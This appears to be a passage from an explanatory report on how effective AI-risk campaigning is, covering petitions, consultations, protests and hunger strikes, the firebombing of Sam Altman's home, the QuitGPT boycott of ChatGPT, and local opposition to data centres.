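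More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, have also signed a Finnish call for human control of AI and mandatory testing of frontier models before release, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, did not sign, and Britain had not signed by late September.

### Does it matter how many people sign?

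Who signs an open letter seems to matter more than how many people sign it. The pause letter had many times more names than the extinction statement, yet governments did more of what the statement asked. The comparison is not a fair test, because a politician can agree that something is a priority without giving anything up, whereas a pause would have cost companies money.

Campaigners also seem to think that who signs matters more than how many sign. Miotti and Hunt both introduce the October 2025 statement by naming its eminent signatories. A general or a Nobel laureate might get a minister to read such an appeal, while the hundred-thousandth signature from the public adds almost nothing.

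People who aren't famous may have more influence through an organisation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Legislators already listen to such groups on other subjects. A teacher who persuades her union to take a position probably adds more than she would by signing as an individual, though no experiment has compared the two.

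The number of signatures matters more for official petitions, but only around the thresholds, so an extra signature helps most when a petition has 9,900 and does little when it has 10,100. Vidgen and Yasseri found that petitions were less likely to keep growing after passing each threshold, perhaps because organisers and signatories thought they had won.

### What officials do with consultation responses

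Officials consider the reasons given in consultation responses rather than counting them as votes. When a US agency proposes a regulation, it must by law consider the comments it receives and answer the significant ones. A court can strike down a regulation if the agency ignored a serious objection. One person who points out a real flaw can therefore create a legal problem for the agency that 50,000 identical complaints would not. Agencies often use software to group identical comments, so staff can read the text once and note how many people sent it.

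*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US regulations with the final versions of those regulations. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not in the direction that others wanted. *Lost in the Flood?* (Steven Balla and colleagues, 2022) examined mass comment campaigns at the Environmental Protection Agency and found the agency less responsive to them than to more technical comments. Neither study was an experiment, and businesses may have had more success because they asked for changes that agencies found easier to make.

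Fraud has made large numbers of comments even less persuasive. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and went ahead with the repeal. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded millions supporting repeal, and one college student had generated millions opposing it.

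In February 2025, the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It was the largest US consultation on AI and received more than 10,000 comments from individuals, companies, universities and campaign groups. Because it was a request for ideas rather than a proposed regulation, officials had no duty to explain how they used the comments.

Many individuals objected to companies training AI on copyrighted work without permission. The plan released in July made no concessions to them, and Trump said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their systems learn from. OpenAI and Google had asked for freedom to train on such material. OpenAI had also asked for relief from state AI laws, and under the plan, federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding.

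The companies therefore got much more of what they wanted than the individuals did, but the administration already favoured light regulation and might have written the same plan without reading any comments. The plan also backed research into how AI models work internally and government testing for national security risks, both of which AI safety groups support. A specific proposal that fits a government's existing goals probably has a better chance of succeeding than an objection to those goals.

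Respondents to a British consultation on copyright and AI did somewhat better. The government's preferred option was to let companies train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The consultation received 11,587 responses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though some people answered twice. Only about 3% of those who used the online survey supported the government's option. In March 2026, ministers said they needed to do more work before deciding on a long-term approach.

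The responses probably helped to stall the opt-out plan, but so did famous musicians and repeated defeats in the House of Lords. Writers and artists still don't have the disclosure law that many of them wanted. Delaying a proposal was easier than getting a new one adopted, as in the American contests over state AI laws.

### Does signing replace costlier action?

Critics of online petitions worry that people sign, feel they have done their part, and then do nothing more demanding. *Do petitions work?* (2025), by the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, raises this possibility by asking whether petitions are an "emotional release valve". Vidgen and Yasseri quote two political scientists who take the opposite view, that people who sign a petition can more easily move on to contacting a politician or volunteering.

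There is experimental evidence both that low-effort actions replace more demanding ones and that they lead to them. *Substitute or Stepping Stone?* (Schumann and Klein, 2015) reports three experiments on low-effort online actions. People who had taken such an action were less willing to join a demonstration or a panel discussion, apparently because the easy action had satisfied their wish to help the group. This supports critics of low-effort actions, but the experiments mostly measured what people said they would do.

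*The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), by Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza, found in one experiment that showing public support for a cause made little difference to later donations. The researchers gave some students a poppy to wear in public, others a poppy in an envelope, and a third group nothing, then asked everyone to donate to veterans. Students who received the poppy privately gave the most, while those who wore it publicly gave about as much as those who got nothing.

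The classic evidence on the other side is *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. They asked some Californian householders to sign a petition, and two weeks later a different person asked them to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign in the front garden. Almost half agreed, compared with 17% of householders whom nobody had approached before. The groups were small, and later studies of the technique found much weaker effects on average.

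These experiments did not involve AI, and none of them followed petition signatories for months to see whether they became activists. They do suggest that what a campaign does after people sign matters a good deal. A campaign that only thanks its signatories may lose them, while one that promptly asks them to contact a named legislator can use the petition to recruit. Signing takes only two minutes, and the larger mistake would be to let it replace a call the signatory was otherwise going to make.

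## Do protests and boycotts help or backfire?

Peaceful protests have sometimes won votes for a movement, and riots have lost votes. The best evidence comes from American movements far larger than the one against AI, whose marches in London have drawn a few hundred people. Nobody appears to have measured whether an AI protest changed public opinion. A boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 may have helped push OpenAI to amend a military contract, but the organisers encouraged people to switch to other frontier AI companies.

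### Who has marched, and what they want

The London march in late February 2026 was the largest AI protest in Britain up to then. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 people were there at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, which included an assembly where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen.

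PauseAI UK marched again on 21 November, and Anews put the turnout at "hundreds". Protesters also held two much smaller rallies in San Francisco that autumn. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) each reported about two dozen people. The second rally was part of a national walkout organised by Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions launched in August.

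| Date in 2026 | Place | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind | About 300 at the peak | That the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause |
| 17 September | San Francisco, outside a technology conference | About two dozen | An end to the AI race |
| 20 October | OpenAI's headquarters, with other rallies across 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI | A freeze on AI development until the public and Congress set limits |
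| 21 November | London, from near the BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds | A halt to frontier AI development, and tighter regulation |

*Go Mobilize*, a forum essay comparing AI protests with those against genetically modified crops, argued that a dramatic event could rapidly turn the public against AI. The Hugging Face breach in July and the warnings from Anthropic staff in September look like events of that kind, but they did not quickly produce mass protests. People may have called Congress or opposed data centres instead, or they may have been worried but not wanted to march.

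The protesters also want different things. One sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", while marchers in London told the news agency Anadolu, in interviews carried by Yeni Şafak, that they feared human extinction. A broad coalition can bring out more people, but a politician can more easily satisfy some of them with small concessions. Several London placards were about extinction or advanced AI, although extinction came last in both message tests that compared it with nearer harms.

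### Blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI keeps its protests legal. Stop AI, a loosely organised group in the San Francisco area, uses civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and without violence. It wants a permanent, worldwide ban on AI development.

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). A jury later convicted one of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly.

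The judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because it raised free-speech issues, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could pay off her fines with 128 hours of community service. Supporters called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

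Kaufmyn had argued necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, testified for her, but the jury rejected the defence, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. Another jury could decide differently, but other protesters would be unwise to count on the same defence if a leading expert could not persuade this one.

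The blockade doesn't seem to have changed what OpenAI builds. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was shifting its focus from company executives to San Francisco's city legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". This makes sense if the group wants a binding rule, though a city has far less power over frontier AI than Congress does.

Activists also went on hunger strike in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for about a month. In London, Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind for about a week, and Denys Sheremet for about two. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if his competitors did too.

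Hassabis's remark in early 2026 about backing a joint pause came close to this. He made it months after the hunger strike, and there is no public evidence that the strike influenced him.

### What the rain showed about the Tea Party

Big protests tend to happen where a cause is already popular, so if a town with a large rally later votes for the protesters' side, it might have done so without the rally. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott used the weather to get around this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013).

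Researchers studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Several hundred thousand people attended its rallies across the US on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns. Rain kept people at home in some counties. The researchers compared those counties with dry ones that had been about equally likely to get rain.

The movement grew stronger in the counties where it didn't rain, and more people there supported its positions. Republicans won more votes in those counties in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress whose districts had large rallies later voted more conservatively. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who weren't there.

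These results depend on rain having affected politics only through the rallies. Jonathan Mellon's *Rain, Rain, Go Away* lists nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could undermine such a study. This is a serious problem for studies of election-day rain, which might keep voters at home or put them in a bad mood, but it is less serious here because one wet Wednesday is unlikely to have affected an election 18 months later in many other ways. A bigger worry is that rain falls over whole regions at once. If a few storms happened to cover areas already moving away from the Republicans, the rallies would look more effective than they were.

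### Peaceful protest and riots in the 1960s

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares peaceful and violent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In presidential elections, counties near peaceful protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats, then the party more closely associated with civil rights. Peaceful protests had the most influence on newspapers, politicians and the public when police or white mobs attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about crime and disorder.

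Wasow also used rain to test whether riots caused a backlash. After the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, riots broke out in more than 100 cities, but they were less likely where it rained. He estimates that the riots moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so the size of the backlash is very uncertain. Still, the evidence that riots did harm is stronger than the evidence that peaceful protests helped, because Wasow used rainfall to estimate only the effect of the riots. His estimate for peaceful protests relies on statistical controls, which may have missed some differences between counties near those protests and other counties.

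### Do radicals help or hurt the moderates?

Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look reasonable, or make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, either animal rights or climate. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the researchers randomly varied whether the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and whether it had radical aims. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates seemed milder by comparison. Radical aims did not have this effect.

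However, in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics, such as blocking roads and vandalism, reduced support for the movements that used them. Both findings could be true, since people may reject the radicals and warm to the moderates. Which effect matters more depends on whether politicians negotiate with the moderates or use the radicals as an excuse to ignore the whole movement.

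In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after, and found that support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The rise is small, though, and a UN climate summit under way at the time may have contributed to it.

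Disruptive protests also don't seem to have turned the British public against climate policy. Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each around an earlier round of Just Stop Oil protests and found no loss of support for climate policies. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in which some people read an article about such protests. Those who read it were much more likely than the others to name the environment as one of Britain's main problems, and slightly more likely to support policies such as phasing out petrol cars. But fewer described themselves as environmentalists, and the article had no measurable effect on concern about climate change or on what people intended to do.

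The results for animal rights are less favourable. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found mixed effects after activists disrupted the 2023 Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. The protest made people think more about the treatment of animals. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* concludes that such disruption may worsen attitudes in the short term, but that the backlash seems to fade.

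Much of this British research comes from one organisation, whose founder used to work with Extinction Rebellion, so independent teams should repeat it. Climate change and animal welfare were familiar subjects in Britain long before these protests, but people who know little about AI risk might judge the cause mainly by the first protest they hear about.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later. Prosecutors say he hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he was carrying a document that warned of "our impending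 extinction" and threatened Altman.

Moreno-Gama faces state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Moreno-Gama had been active on PauseAI's online forum two years earlier (Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*). PauseAI banned him after the attack and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for" (Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026)). Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

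Two days after the fire, someone in a car fired a shot near Altman's home, and police arrested two people. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* gives no motive for the shooting, so the incident is not evidence of a campaign of violence against AI companies.

No published poll appears to have measured how the attack affected opinion of AI companies or their critics. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues are weak evidence that the attack made PauseAI look moderate, because their participants read about two clearly separate groups, whereas news reports connected the suspect to PauseAI itself. That connection could easily have cancelled out any benefit from the contrast. Wasow's findings on riots suggest that the attack could have backfired, though a riot involving thousands of people differs a good deal from an attack for which police arrested one man. Trying to kill someone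 is wrong regardless of its effect on public opinion.

### Would this work for a march of a few hundred people?

Many Tea Party rallies also drew only a few hundred people, so the small size of the AI marches doesn't show that they are ineffective. Where the marchers live may matter more. The Tea Party held rallies all over the country, where members of Congress could see crowds of their own constituents, while the London marches brought people to one city. If the 300 people at the February march had come from all over Britain, there would have been fewer than one marcher for every two MPs.

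Tea Party supporters also had an obvious party to vote for, the Republicans. No large party in Britain or the United States campaigns for a pause in AI development, so someone who becomes worried about AI after watching a march may have no suitable candidate to support.

The October walkout was more like the Tea Party's day of rallies, because a new organisation held events in many places at once. Researchers could try to compare the rainy places with the dry ones, but there were far fewer rallies than the Tea Party held, and if most were as small as the one at OpenAI, rain could hardly have changed turnout enough to have a measurable effect.

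The peaceful protesters Wasow studied gained public sympathy partly because newspapers showed police and mobs attacking them. AI marchers have faced no comparable attacks. A retired teacher's jailing drew some attention, but she had helped block a company's door and refused an offer to protest nearby, so many people may have thought the sentence fair.

The radical flank effect depends on people knowing about both the moderates and the radicals. In the experiments, the researchers told participants about both. Few members of the public are likely to have heard of both PauseAI and Stop AI.

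There has been very little research on AI protests themselves. Nadel (2025) said in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* that there was virtually no evidence on how to do this. He runs Social Change Lab and was asking for money to study the question, so he had a reason to stress the gap. His organisation's British trial of March 2026 filled part of that gap, but it tested messages about different harms. No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to an AI march or blockade. Researchers could do this cheaply by randomly showing people news reports of a lawful march, a blockade or neither, then asking what they think of AI regulation and of each protest group.

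The most realistic benefit of a small march may be its effect on the people who take part. Larger Tea Party rallies led to stronger local groups. Someone who meets other worried people at a march may later write to an MP or help organise the next march. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told Transformer that the small protest of 2025 had led to the one in February. Attendance rose from a few dozen to about 300, which is consistent with his account, but Pull the Plug's involvement could also explain the increase.

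*Go Mobilize* points out that a small march can also get a lot of publicity. Turkish news outlets covered the November march in London, which is impressive for a crowd of hundreds, but coverage in Turkey probably puts little pressure on British ministers.

### How a boycott puts pressure on a company

A boycott can cost a company money if enough customers leave. It can also damage the company's reputation, which can make it harder to recruit staff, raise money and deal with governments, even if sales don't fall.

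Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and when their reputation was already declining. A boycott can therefore succeed without a large fall in sales if it embarrasses the company.

King found boycotts through newspaper reports, so he missed those without coverage. Most of these presumably failed, so the typical boycott probably does worse than the ones he studied. Media attention may also partly reflect how badly a company has behaved, in which case some companies might have changed course without a boycott.

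### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT began in late January 2026, when a few dozen left-leaning young activists asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. They objected mainly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) supporting Donald Trump. They also objected to US immigration authorities using a recruitment tool based on an OpenAI model, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*.

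The campaign grew after 27 February, when Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The figures the organisers claimed rose quickly, but they were not all counts of the same thing.

| When in 2026 | Claimed participants | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
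| By 12 February | More than 17,000 | People who signed up on the campaign's website |
| Later in February | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel |
| Early March | More than 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges to stop using ChatGPT, and posts sharing news of the boycott |

Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) notes that nobody could independently verify the 700,000 figure. The 2.5 million figure in KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) doesn't show how many people left, because it includes people who shared a post and might still use ChatGPT every day. Even if all 2.5 million had stopped, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

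Independent data show a real but short-term reaction. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, that almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February as the day before. US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day and by another 5% on Sunday. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, became the most popular free app on Apple's US store, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

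The effect on the number of ChatGPT users was much smaller. Daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but some of that was probably the normal weekend dip, since many people use ChatGPT for work or study. Compared with the previous week, the number was down by only 2%. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. Lee's figures end on 3 March, too early to show whether people came back. They also cannot show how much revenue OpenAI lost, since most users don't pay and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription.

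eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that Altman responded by admitting OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal. He also said he would amend the contract to rule out using the company's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens.

The speed of the response and the small fall in use suggest that reputation mattered more than revenue, as King's research would predict. But OpenAI faced criticism beyond the boycott. Anthropic had just given up a contract over the same issue, which made OpenAI look bad by comparison, and journalists would have pointed this out even if nobody had cancelled. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had already agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's in its deal with OpenAI. The amendment may therefore have spelled out a promise that OpenAI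 thought it had already made.

The concession could reduce one kind of misuse, but it did nothing about loss of control. OpenAI also gave up little, since it kept the contract. A demand to stop training more powerful models would threaten the company's whole business, so winning it would probably take far more than a few days of bad publicity. *Go Mobilize* predicts that campaigns aimed at AI companies will fail because AI developers care less about short-term profit than biotechnology companies do.

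People who join a boycott to reduce AI risk should also consider where their money goes next. QuitGPT suggested switching to Claude or Google's Gemini, whose makers are also building frontier AI. Switching may reward a company for refusing a particular military use, but it does not slow the development of more powerful systems. Cancelling without a replacement at least takes money out of the industry. Either way, the company needs to know why the customer left. One customer who cancelled ChatGPT got a survey about what OpenAI could have done to keep him, which is a good place to ask for a specific safety measure.

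## What can residents achieve through local government?

Residents can stop a data centre, because developers usually need local permission to build one. Opposition ended at least 25 American projects in 2025 and another 16 in the third quarter of 2026. There is little evidence that this has slowed frontier AI. Developers can build elsewhere, and most objectors want lower bills, secure water and less noise.

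### The decisions a data centre needs

An American project usually needs several approvals, and residents can take part in most of them. The details vary by state and town.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | A planning commission advises, then an elected council or board votes | Speak at the hearings and write to members |
| Special permits and exceptions | The council or a zoning board | Testify; neighbours can often appeal to a court |
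| Air and other environmental permits | A state agency | Comment in writing or ask for a hearing |
| Water supply | A city utility or water district | Speak at a board meeting |
| Grid connection | The electricity company, the grid operator and the state utility commission | Comment, or apply to join the commission's case |
| Tax relief | The city, county or state | Speak before the vote, if it is public |

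Residents normally have the most influence over zoning, because local politicians vote on it in public. But if the local code already allows data centres on a site, planning staff may approve one without a hearing. In that case, residents need to get the code changed before a developer applies.

In England, residents can send the council comments on planning applications. A developer can appeal to the national government against a refusal, but objectors can only ask a court whether an approval was lawful. In 2025 ministers approved a data centre at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire that the council had refused.

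Starting early helps residents. Carbon Direct, a company that advises businesses on climate, found that when organised opponents were already present at a project's first public hearing, the political outcome was largely settled by then. It also says that late offers of benefits consistently fail to win people over. But it studied only projects that opponents had stopped or stalled, so it can't know how often such offers work.

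The way a project ends can also affect how soon the developer can apply again. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a Carbon Direct study (Gutierrez, 2026), describes how Google used a shell company to conceal its identity when it proposed a data centre in Indianapolis. A resident's request for public records led a journalist to identify Google as the developer. Google withdrew minutes before the council's decisive vote, which allowed it to apply again after three months instead of a year. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the county board voted not to let a developer withdraw, and then refused the project.

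### A refusal in Pennsylvania and an approval in Michigan

In spring 2026, the developer Brian O'Neill and his company MLP Ventures applied to build five data centres in King of Prussia, near Philadelphia. Residents packed meetings of the Upper Merion Township planning commission to complain about energy, water, noise and property values, and more than 18,000 people signed an online petition. The developers then withdrew their applications, according to PhillyVoice's *Data center developers withdraw applications for King of Prussia project* (2026).

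1. In July the planning commission voted against recommending three of the five data centres.
2. In August the township's elected supervisors rejected all five. The township said the developers had provided too little information about the project's effects and had not met its new zoning rules.
3. The developers filed seven applications with the zoning hearing board, some seeking exceptions to the rules and others seeking to reverse an earlier decision. The board moved to dismiss the appeals because it lacked jurisdiction, and the developers withdrew the applications on 19 October.
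4. The developers had also sued in the county court. They argue that the new rules should not apply because they submitted their plans days before the township formally adopted them.

The residents may therefore still lose. The petition and the crowds probably made it easier for the supervisors to refuse, but the township had to give reasons based on its zoning rules. A board that refused a data centre because AI might kill everyone would find its decision much harder to defend in court.

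In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre campus that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The township soon settled, letting the project go ahead in return for payments to the community and some limits on the site. Fortune (2026) puts the cost of the data centre at $16 billion and reports that construction began within weeks of the vote against it.

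A small township that refuses a rich developer's data center has a strong reason to settle if the developer sues, because losing in court could cost more than the township's annual budget. In June 2026, Rob Bresnahan, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, introduced a bill to protect municipalities from federal lawsuits over such refusals, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*.

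An approval isn't always final either. The town council of Warrenton, Virginia, approved an Amazon data centre by four votes to three in 2023. Gutierrez reports that voters removed all four supporters the next year. The new council reversed the approval, and a court later ruled the permit illegal.

### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Three organisations publish the most widely quoted counts of data center cancellations. Heatmap Pro counts cancellations, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Data Center Watch, an initiative of the research firm 10a Labs, also counts delays. Fortune reported its total for 2025, and later figures appear in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, counted cancellations in the third quarter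 of 2026, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Period | Tracker | Projects | Announced value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | 25 | Not given | Cancelled |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
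| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

Relae uses a narrower definition, so the last row doesn't show that opposition collapsed over the summer. Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments refused seven of the projects and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion.

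A blocked project won't be built at that site unless the developer applies again, while a delayed one may still open later. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones over two years. If the same ratio held in early 2026, only about $37 billion of the $130 billion was blocked.

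According to Gutierrez, Carbon Direct built its list by searching other trackers, local news and government records for projects that had failed or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. It included a project only if it judged local opposition to be the cause, and if the project would use at least 100 megawatts or the developer described it as serving AI. It found 46 such projects in 20 states. Developers withdrew 20, local governments refused seven and banned three, 14 had only stalled, and three came back in a modified form. (These add up to 47, so Gutierrez seems to have counted one project twice.) The stalled and modified projects, more than a third of the total, could still go ahead.

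The hardest part is working out what caused a delay. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the 140 data centres due to open that year would be late (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). But Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes alongside opposition. Analysts at SemiAnalysis dispute the claim that half of the capacity is late and say many sites are on schedule. If a developer must wait a year for electrical equipment anyway, a six-month planning dispute may add no further delay.

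The counts also come from organisations that benefit commercially if the problem looks large. Data Center Watch charges for its detailed reports, and Carbon Direct advises developers to plan for opposition sooner. The dollar values are no more reliable, because they come mostly from developers' announcements about buildings that might never have found a tenant.

### Moratoriums and the Texas pause

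Many communities now act before anyone proposes a data centre. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes local and state governments pausing development while they write rules on land, water and electricity. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has imposed a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very largest ones.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some measures last only 180 days. Others cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, far too little for a frontier training site. But state law often protects projects that already have approval. The article adds that operating sites may become more valuable as new ones get harder to build, so a moratorium could help the companies that built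 first.

The largest pause began in Texas on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid. ERCOT, the grid's operator, could not approve any more until the audit was complete. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) gives his reasons as grid reliability, water and community interests. He did not cite any danger from AI systems themselves.

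The scale of the requests explains the Texas governor's concern about the grid. Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, reports that projects had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand of 91 gigawatts. About 90% of the requested power was for data centres. Developers could never have built all of these projects, and many of the requests were probably speculative.

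The pause may also have left out about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region and data centres that generate all their own power. Lawyers quickly suggested that developers in a hurry consider ways to start without ERCOT, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

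The audit may matter more for AI risk than the pause because it requires developers to disclose who owns each project and how much power it will use. A regulator would need the same information to enforce limits on frontier AI.

### Does stopping a data centre reduce AI risk?

Supporters of this strategy argue that frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, so making it scarcer would slow development and give governments time to act. Whether this works depends on how much computing capacity residents can block.

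The Saline campus is meant to draw about 1.4 gigawatts, more than five times as much as a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina. The developer of the Wake County project withdrew it after residents objected, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Losing one project of that size is therefore a small setback for a company that can build a campus as large as Saline.

The blocked projects matter more in total. The 25 that Heatmap Pro counted in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, enough for three sites like Saline. That is about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need by 2035, but nearly 30% of the 16 gigawatts that developers planned to finish in 2026, by Sightline Climate's count. The second comparison overstates the opponents' effect, because many of the cancelled projects would have opened in different years.

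These figures overstate the loss of computing power if developers replaced any of the cancelled projects, and no published study appears to have tracked whether they did. The long queue in Texas suggests that developers have many alternatives, and some could go abroad, where American regulators would have less control over them. Moving takes time, so opponents may still delay some computing capacity even if they prevent very little.

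Even a real shortage of computing power might not slow the most dangerous work. Many blocked data centres would have run ordinary cloud services or chatbots. A company short of computing power could limit customers' use and keep training its next model.

The political argument for this strategy is stronger. Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Lehigh University, told Channel NewsAsia that Trump supporters and liberals stand side by side at these meetings, according to UA.News. Few AI campaigns have such broad support. Planetizen reported in November that some incoming Democratic leaders in the House wanted a national moratorium on new data centres. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that sets the terms for votes in the House, called for an immediate change of course.

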